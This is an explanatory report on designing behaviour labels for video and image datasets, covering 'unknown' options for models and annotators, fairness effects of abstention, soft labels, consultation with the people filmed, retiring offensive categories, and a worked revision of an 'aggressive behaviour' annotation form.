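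The method makes use of the network's mistakes. It first gives every test face one of the known labels. If surprise is the missing category, surprised faces receive various wrong labels, such as "happy" and "afraid". The method then trains a network on all of these labels while limiting how much it memorises wrong ones. Because the labels for surprised faces follow no pattern, they are hard to learn, and their loss stays high.

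When the researchers gave every surprised face the same label, "happy", the AUROC fell from 0.918 to 0.803. This matters for cultural bias because misreadings across cultures are often consistent. If a network always labels a Trobriand threat face "afraid", that consistency makes it harder for the method to detect the face as unknown. The method also scored lower on expressions that combine two basic ones (0.771) and on AffectNet (0.674), where contempt was the unknown category and many of the stored labels are unreliable.

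The method did not transfer well to video. *Open-Set Video-based Facial Expression Recognition with Human Expression-sensitive Prompting* (2024) reports AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.58 for it in two tests, only slightly better than guessing. The paper's own video method did better, by about 18% in one comparison. A strong result on photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can recognise unfamiliar expressions in ordinary footage.

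### Language models with an "unknown" option

Language and vision-language models now do some annotation. A team can add "unknown" to the prompt as an allowed answer, but it is less certain that the models use it sensibly.

In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether the conclusions of logic problems were true or false. Every problem had a definite answer, but adding "Unknown" as a third option cut the models' average accuracy from 79.4% to 59.5%.

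That drop doesn't by itself show that the option did harm, because a model that knew 59% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 79% without the option and 59% with it. To test whether the models were abstaining on problems they could solve, the researchers removed the option and retested them on the problems they had answered "Unknown". The models got about 66% right, when guessing would have given 50%. If they either knew the answer or guessed at random, they knew it for roughly a third of these problems. Similarly, an analysis of their written reasoning found that 41% of the responses reached the correct conclusion before answering "Unknown". Much of the abstention was therefore reasonable, but a substantial part was on problems the models could solve.

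The models also chose the third option almost as often when it was called "Triangular" or "Cerulean". One wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Having an extra option evidently mattered more than its wording. On questions with four substantive options, however, adding "Unknown" changed accuracy by at most about four points. In one family of models, the larger versions were less likely to abstain unnecessarily.

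Some vision-language models make the opposite mistake. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas, 2026) tested how well two small models could match descriptions to pictures of birds and dogs. When "none of the above" replaced the correct description, Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it for only 3.2% of the birds and 3.8% of the dogs, and InternVL 2.5-8B for 17.7% and 33.5%. Both models were right every time in an easier test where the wrong answers had nothing to do with dogs. Models like these might therefore reject "bungee jumping" for a child flapping his hands but accept "clapping".

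Neither the logic test nor the image test concerned human behaviour, and the strongest models at the end of 2026 are more capable than any model in either test. The closest evidence on human behaviour is the test by Abdullah and colleagues, where the best model answered "None" for only about half of the clips that didn't show the suggested action.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides further evidence that models abstain too little. It tested 20 language models on more than 35,000 questions with no definite answer, such as how much medicine to give a dog of unspecified weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average, and some models gave a firm answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. Most of the tested models are now two or more generations old.

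These results conflict less than they seem to, because Ling's team counted abstentions on problems that had answers, while Kirichenko's team looked mainly at questions that had none. A team that wants to use a model as an annotator should test it on both kinds of question with its own material. It could mix clips that clearly show a listed action with clips of behaviour it knows is missing from the list, and count how often the model answers "unknown" for each. The form of the question may matter too. Asking whether a clip shows "being excited" resembles a true-or-false problem, so an "unknown" option might cause more unnecessary abstentions there than in a choice among ten actions.

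### When abstention widens the gap between groups

Abstention usually makes a model more accurate on the clips it still labels, but that average can hide harm to a smaller group. In this invented example, a classifier labels children "distressed" or "not distressed". It learned mostly from non-autistic children and tends to label hand-flapping "distressed" with high confidence. The team then lets it abstain whenever its confidence is low:

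| | Non-autistic children (1,000 clips) | Autistic children (100 clips) | All clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when it labels every clip | 85% | 60% | 83% |
| Share of clips on which it abstains | 25% | 50% | 27% |
| Accuracy on the clips it still labels | 93% | 50% | 91% |

Abstention raises overall accuracy by eight points but widens the gap between the groups from 25 points to 43. The team could miss this if it looked only at overall accuracy. The classifier makes many of its mistakes about autistic children with high confidence, so the threshold doesn't catch them, and many of the clips it now marks "unknown" are ones it had labelled correctly.

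Jones and colleagues found that letting real models abstain can widen the accuracy gap between groups. They raised the confidence a model needed to give an answer, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, and measured each group's accuracy. Average accuracy always improved. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, letting the model abstain on half of the items raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-off group, but from 77% to 95% for the next worst. In a test of hair colour in photographs, the worst-off group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more.

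The models had learned shortcuts that failed for some groups. In the X-ray data, for instance, patients with fluid around the lungs often had a chest tube to drain it, so a model could learn to look for the tube. It would then miss untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. Jones and colleagues also proved that, when a group's confidence scores have a certain symmetric shape, accuracy for that group rises steadily as the model abstains more if it starts above 50%, and falls steadily if it starts below. If the scores are lopsided, accuracy can fall even when it starts above 50%, as in the invented example.

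Their remedy was to correct the model before letting it abstain. They trained it to reduce the loss of whichever group was doing worst,

$$L = \max_{g}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell \mid g\,\right]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example and *g* is the group. With these models, abstention improved accuracy for the worst-off groups too. The method requires somebody to record each person's group in the training data, which would be difficult for autism or cultural background.

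A team can also build fairness into the decision to abstain. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports an income-prediction test where ordinary abstention left a gap of 40 percentage points between white men and Black women in one type of error. Rejecting predictions that seemed likely to be unfair cut the range across groups to about 20 points. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstention rules based on confidence disadvantage small subgroups most, and proposes abstaining only when the data give enough evidence to reject every possible answer.

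At a minimum, a team should report how often its model abstains for each group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) reports this for models that predict pupils' answers and abstain on about a fifth of cases. The rates were 19–22% for every gender category, but they were higher for pupils in Years 9 to 11 (22–29%) than for those in Years 5 to 8 (15–18%). The paper attributes the increase to differences in difficulty and doesn't treat it as unfair.

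Equal rates of "unknown" aren't necessarily the right goal. To bring the autistic children's rate in the example down to 25%, the classifier would have to label 25 more clips it was unsure about. It was wrong on 30% of such clips, so this would add seven or eight wrong labels. A high rate for one group is better treated as a reason to collect more clips of that group or revise the list.

In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) examine unequal abstention under British law, using credit decisions and predictions of reoffending. If a model abstains more often for people from some groups, those people may wait longer and depend more on an individual official's judgement. The researchers argue that this could be unlawful discrimination even if the threshold for abstaining is the same for everyone. They think it is legally safer to show the official the uncertain prediction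 with a warning, but they aren't sure that this would lead to better decisions.

Their solution works less well for behaviour labels. A credit model's uncertain prediction is at least one of the two possible outcomes, whereas a clip that belongs under "other" has no correct label on the list. Showing a guard "fighting (uncertain)" for an unfamiliar dance would still suggest a fight.

A bare "unknown" can also cause trouble if a security system treats whatever it can't name as suspicious, as some anomaly detectors do with rare behaviour. If every "unknown" in the example led to a staff check, autistic children would face checks on half of their clips and other children on a quarter. A school could prevent this by never letting "unknown" trigger an alert or go into a pupil's record. The system would then miss some real incidents that the model failed to recognise, so staff would still have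 to watch for them. In a home monitor, by contrast, "unknown" could reasonably prompt the question "Are you okay?"

Labelling every clip isn't fair either. In the example, it gives autistic children 40 wrong labels, while abstention gives them 25 and leaves 50 clips unlabelled. Abstention is better for the children if somebody who knows them reviews those 50 clips, but it may be worse if a guard is sent for each one.

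## Other ways to design behaviour labels

An "unknown" answer lets annotators reject a bad label, but the label stays on the list. Dataset builders can also reword labels, store several answers for each clip, consult the people in the videos or delete categories. They can combine most of these methods with an unknown category, and some work badly without one.

### Describing the movement first

One option is to label what people visibly do and interpret it later. AViD uses the label "nodding head" instead of "nodding yes" because the same action can mean different things in different cultures.

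Piergiovanni and Ryoo did not apply this rule throughout. Their list has "shaking head" but no label for nodding, and it includes "stealing", "arguing" and "throwing tantrum". A woman cutting a bicycle lock looks the same whether she is stealing the bicycle or has lost her key. Their label hierarchy also puts "pillow fight" under "fighting" and "headbanging" under "dancing". The SSBD dataset uses nearly the same term, "head banging", for a sign of autism.

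Researchers who study animals have a particular reason to avoid meaning labels, because they can't ask an animal what it was trying to do. For *Mouse Lockbox Dataset*, Reiske, Boon and colleagues (2025) filmed 12 mice opening small mechanical locks to reach an oat flake. They rejected labels such as "exploring" because these depend heavily on human interpretation. Their annotators instead recorded "proximity" (the snout is within a centimetre of a lock), "touch" (a front paw is on it) and "bite".

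Two trained people annotated each video. The F1 scores comparing their answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.88 for proximity and from 0.63 to 0.88 for touch, depending on the lock, but from 0.17 to 0.62 for biting, which the cameras rarely captured clearly. A form label is therefore reliable only if the movement is visible on camera, and annotators need a "cannot tell" option when it isn't.

Annotation in the mouse project took 6.2 to 11.5 times as long as the videos lasted. At that pace, one person would need roughly 11,000 to 21,000 hours for the 650,000 ten-second clips in Kinetics-700. Annotators of most video datasets could work faster, because they don't need the mouse project's timing accuracy of a tenth of a second.

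Labels that describe only the form of a behaviour are not enough for the many uses that also need its meaning. A team can ask for a description of the movement first and an interpretation separately, much as Li and colleagues did for autism screening. The interpretation may still be wrong, but somebody can correct it later without describing the clip again.

### Keeping every answer

When annotators interpret a movement differently, a team can store all of their answers as a soft label. Suppose ten annotators watch two boys grappling on a sofa. Six answer "play", three answer "fight" and one answers "cannot tell", so the soft label is 60%, 30% and 10%. The training loss then compares each of these shares, *p*, with the model's probability, *q*, for the same answer:

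$$L_{\text{soft}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln q_k$$

Here is how two invented models would score:

| | Probabilities for "play", "fight", "cannot tell" | Loss with the majority label, "play" | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.94, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.06 | 1.39 |
| Model B | 0.65, 0.25, 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.90 |

Both models predict "play", so they score the same on accuracy. Training on the majority label favours Model A because it is nearly certain, while training on the soft label favours Model B because its probabilities match the split among annotators.

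Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared the two kinds of training on classifying photographs of everyday things, rating the politeness of messages, and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on the sentence pairs and hardly changed on the other two. The distance between the models' probabilities and the annotators' answers, measured as KL divergence, fell by 32% for the photographs, 16% for politeness and 13% for the sentence pairs. The paper gives 32% as the average fall, but these three results average about 20%.

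Collecting that many answers is expensive. The photographs had about 50 annotators each and the sentence pairs had 100, whereas VideoNet had three per clip. With three annotators, the share who chose any given answer can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

A team with few votes per clip can train on one annotator's vote at a time. The clip of the boys would count as "play" in one round of training and "fight" in another. In *Same Target, Different Basins*, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026) tested this method on photographs. With only 5 to 50 votes per image, its predictions matched the full range of human answers slightly better than those from soft labels did. With all the votes, the two methods performed equally well. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was about 2 percentage points for both methods, compared with 7 for majority labels. Either method works only if the dataset's builders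 keep the individual votes or the share of votes each label received.

Results on offensive language, where disagreement often reflects people's values, are less encouraging. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that soft labels brought no significant improvement on contested posts, where about 70% of the models' predictions still matched the majority. In a study of sexism in Arabic comments, *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), soft labels brought models closer to the annotators on contested comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The models also treated more comments as contested than the annotators had.

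A model trained perfectly on soft labels still gives a small group's interpretation a low probability. If 10% of annotators recognise lowered eyes as a sign of respect, the model should give that interpretation a probability of 10%. A system that acts on the most probable label would then always ignore it.

Storing separate answers for each group avoids this, as long as each group has annotators. *NUTMEG* (2025) describes simulations in which researchers needed more annotations to estimate the views of smaller groups. If a project assigns annotators at random and a group makes up 10% of the pool, 73% of clips with three annotators (0.9³) will have nobody from that group, as will 21% of clips with fifteen. It is cheaper to recruit people from the group and assign them to the clips where their knowledge matters.

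Somebody must also decide how to use the separate answers. Munir and colleagues describe "jury learning", in which a model's user chooses which groups to count and in what proportions. A school could, for instance, ask how a jury that was half autistic would label a clip. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a different method, for judging whether material is safe. The method learns rules that predict each group's judgements, then adds the smaller groups' distinctive rules to the majority's. The rules can only mark material as more unsafe. That would be a mistake for behaviour labels, because a clip would count as "aggressive" if any one group thought so, and the group that recognised the movement as harmless could not overrule the rest.

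The term "soft label" can also refer to scores produced by classifiers. *AffectNet+* (Fard, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives each face eight such scores, one for each expression. The team trained the classifiers on about 36,000 images that at least two people had labelled, since most AffectNet images had only one annotator. The scores can show that a face resembles both fear and surprise, but they don't record how a group of people disagreed about it.

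### Consulting the people described

People can often explain what they were doing. In *Disability-First AI Dataset Annotation*, Tang, Li and Wu (2026) worked with people who stutter to write guidelines for labelling stuttered speech. They used audio, but labelling stimming on video poses a similar problem.

They started from Sep-28k, a collection of three-second podcast clips. Its annotators were trained but were not clinicians, and they probably didn't stutter. Two researchers who do stutter had already relabelled 2,621 of the clips and changed the labels on more than a quarter of them, even though they had favoured clips on which the original annotators all agreed. Tang and colleagues compared the two versions and found that the new one dropped 939 labels and added 352. The original annotators had often mistaken an ordinary "um" or a pause for thought for stuttering.

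Eight people took part in the new study, seven of whom stutter:

1. Two AI professionals who stutter discussed the faults in existing labels.
2. The same two, followed by two speech-language pathologists, annotated recordings with draft guidelines and talked through their differences.
3. Four people who stutter reviewed annotations of their own speech.

The participants kept all five of Sep-28k's categories, such as "block" (being unable to get a sound out) and "prolongation", but changed how annotators should apply them. The final guidelines tell annotators to listen for breathing and to check the sound outside the marked segment, and they allow several labels for one word. Tang and colleagues also replaced majority voting with successive reviews in which more experienced people can correct earlier annotations. One participant proposed mixed labels such as "/b::/p" for a sound that could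 be a block or a prolongation, which is more informative than "cannot tell".

People who stutter still disagreed with each other. One participant heard a slight block that Wu, who also stutters, could not hear after replaying it. Another, Tatianna, said that one of her blocks sounded exactly like a repetition. Her account is good evidence of what she experienced, but a model that receives only the sound may be unable to tell the two apart. A dataset could store "repeated sound" and "speaker reports a block" as separate labels.

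Tang and colleagues did not train any models, so their study doesn't show that the new guidelines produce better ones. Several participants worked in technology or had led stuttering groups, and the researchers warn that their sample may overrepresent wealthier and more technically skilled people.

Older adults have also described their own activities. For *MyMove* (2022), Kim, Lazar and colleagues gave smartwatches to 13 people aged 61 to 90 and asked them to say aloud, in their own words, what they were doing, for how long and with how much effort. Over seven days the participants made 1,224 recordings, about half of them after a prompt from the watch. The researchers identified 1,885 activities in the recordings and sorted them into 29 categories they chose themselves.

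A dataset should keep both people's own ratings of effort, which record how hard an activity felt, and the sensor's category, which is a better guide to exercise intensity. Participants rated 119 activities with usable heart-rate data as moderate or harder, but only one reached the standard heart-rate threshold for moderate exercise. Digging a flower bed could be hard work for a 75-year-old and still count as light activity by that standard.

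Self-labelling also leaves gaps. One woman often reported watching television because she could easily use the watch while sitting down. Another left out most of her time with her grandchildren because it happened all day long. Only 43% of the activities that Kim and colleagues checked for timing had enough information to be matched to a stretch of sensor data, which would be a serious problem for labelling video.

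The participants could earn up to $150 each, or about a dollar per activity, not counting equipment and the researchers' time. That is far more than the roughly one cent that some online annotation pays. All 13 had university degrees, so they can't represent all older people, just as eight participants can't represent everyone who stutters.

Consultation is still uncommon in some fields. Rizvi (2025), in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, reviewed studies of robots for autistic people and found that most had not involved autistic people at the design stage. A project with little money could ask a small group to review the list of labels and the clips marked "other", then recruit more widely for any labels the group disputes.

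### Retiring categories

Rewording cannot fix some labels. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Fairer Datasets*, reviewed the categories for people in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled images. Twelve graduate students from four countries flagged categories that were offensive, such as slurs, or that could cause offence when misapplied, such as "orphan" and "separatist". Online workers then rated, from 1 to 5, how easily each remaining category brought an image to mind. Yang and colleagues set the cut-off at 4.

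| Outcome | Categories | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as offensive or sensitive | 1,593 | 600,040 |
| Not flagged, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 |
| Not flagged and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 |
| All categories for people | 2,832 | 1,177,284 |

Yang and colleagues planned to remove the flagged categories and advised against training models on those that were hard to picture. Only 5.6% of the categories had neither problem.

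Reviewing a list takes little work compared with labelling a million images, but the tests have weaknesses. "Daughter" scored a perfect 5, although nothing in a photograph shows that a woman is somebody's daughter. Workers also gave low scores to unfamiliar words. "Cotter", a Scottish peasant, scored 1.70, while "peasant" scored 3.36. If a team used the same test on behaviour, workers who had never seen Deaf applause might vote to remove it. It would be better to ask whether two people who know the behaviour could recognise it from the clip.

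A model's accuracy can't replace this review. Yang and colleagues trained a classifier that was right on 89% of images labelled "ancient" (a person who lived in ancient times). It did this well because many of the images showed old artefacts. A classifier might similarly learn to predict "loitering" from the benches in pictures.

Deleting a label also leaves annotators without instructions for its clips. If a team deletes "abnormal" without offering an alternative, the dataset may end up without clips of people who shuffle or use a wheelchair. A vision-language model that writes its own descriptions could still use the word.

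### Context, broader labels and documentation

A context field lets annotators record what happened beforehand, whether there was sound, and whether the people were acting or playing. It must allow "not known" as an answer. Context can help with short clips, such as the three-second ones in Tang and colleagues' study, which sometimes made it hard to tell "um" from "I'm". Collecting context takes time and can reveal private information, such as a diagnosis, that the person did not agree to share.

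If annotators or models can't decide between two specific labels, they can back off to a broader one, as AViD's builders did for cutting strawberries. The broader label must make a weaker claim, however. Suppose a model gives a clip these probabilities:

| Label | Probability | Broader category in AViD |
|---|---|---|
| Wrestling | 0.35 | Fighting |
| Pillow fight | 0.30 | Fighting |
| Slapping | 0.10 | Fighting |
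| Hugging | 0.25 | Touching |

The probability of a broader category is the sum of the probabilities below it, so "fighting" gets 0.75. A model that could not distinguish a game from a fight would therefore report a fight with some confidence. If the hierarchy put all four labels under "physical contact", backing off to that category would give a vague but correct answer.

Dataset documentation helps other people find faults in the labels, though it doesn't correct them. It should explain who wrote the list of labels, which labels they rejected, what instructions annotators received and how often annotators chose each kind of "unknown". It should also describe the annotators. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that 78 of them, more than half, reported nothing about annotators' demographics. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) adds that researchers often publish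 only the final labels, so nobody can later check whether groups of annotators disagreed. In a small project, age, country and disability together could identify an annotator, so the builders may need to publish these details as broad ranges or totals.

### A revised form for "aggressive behaviour"

The label "aggressive behaviour" combines a movement, an intention and often a judgement of character. In an invented example, a silent clip from a care home shows an 80-year-old man pushing a carer's hand away from his shirt. On the original form, annotators answer yes or no to the question "Does this clip show aggressive behaviour?"

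The revised form retires that label and asks about the movement first. Ten annotators answer, and everyone gives the same answers to questions 1 to 4:

| Question | Permitted answers | Answers for this clip |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What movement can you see? Choose all that apply. | Strikes, pushes, grabs, throws, raises arms, other physical contact, other (describe), cannot tell, no action | Pushes |
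| 2. What does the movement make contact with? | Another person, own body, object, nothing, other (describe), cannot tell | Another person |
| 3. Can you see an injury or damage? | Yes (describe), no, cannot tell | No |
| 4. What happened just before? | Describe, or "not shown" | The carer reached for his top button |
| 5. Is this acting, play, sport or ritual? | Yes (which?), no, cannot tell | No: 8; cannot tell: 2 |
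| 6. What does the movement seem to be for? | Attack, self-defence, refusing something, play, asking for help, other (describe), cannot tell | Refusing: 5; attack: 2; other ("startled"): 1; cannot tell: 2 |
| 7. If you chose "cannot tell", why? | View blocked, clip too short, no sound, unfamiliar person or custom, other (describe) | Clip too short: 2; no sound: 2 |
| 8. Has the person, or someone who knows them, explained it? | Yes (who, and what they said), no, not known | The man said he was cold and wanted to keep his shirt on |

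The project's staff answer question 8 after the annotators have finished, so that the man's account doesn't influence the other answers. The dataset stores every vote on questions 5 and 6, along with whatever the annotators chose to disclose about their backgrounds and experience of care work.

People who use the data can then choose a rule that suits their purpose, and the dataset doesn't need to call the man aggressive. If the home wants to protect its staff, it could count every push that lands on a carer, because a frightened resident can hurt somebody too. If it is deciding whether to record the man as dangerous, his reason for pushing matters, and only two of the ten annotators thought the push was an attack.

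The form takes longer to fill in. If the old question takes 10 seconds and the new form takes 60, labelling 10,000 clips with three annotators each would take 500 hours instead of 83. A team could save time by ending the form after question 1 when the answer is "no action". If 90% of the clips ended there, at 15 seconds per annotator, the total would fall to about 163 hours.

The form can't stop annotators from being confident and wrong. All ten might have chosen "attack" if the clip had started a second later, after the carer reached for the button. Researchers could test whether the form reduces errors by giving the old and new versions to separate groups of annotators and comparing their answers with residents' own accounts. For residents with dementia who could not give an account, researchers would have to rely on relatives or carers, who may disagree about what a push meant.
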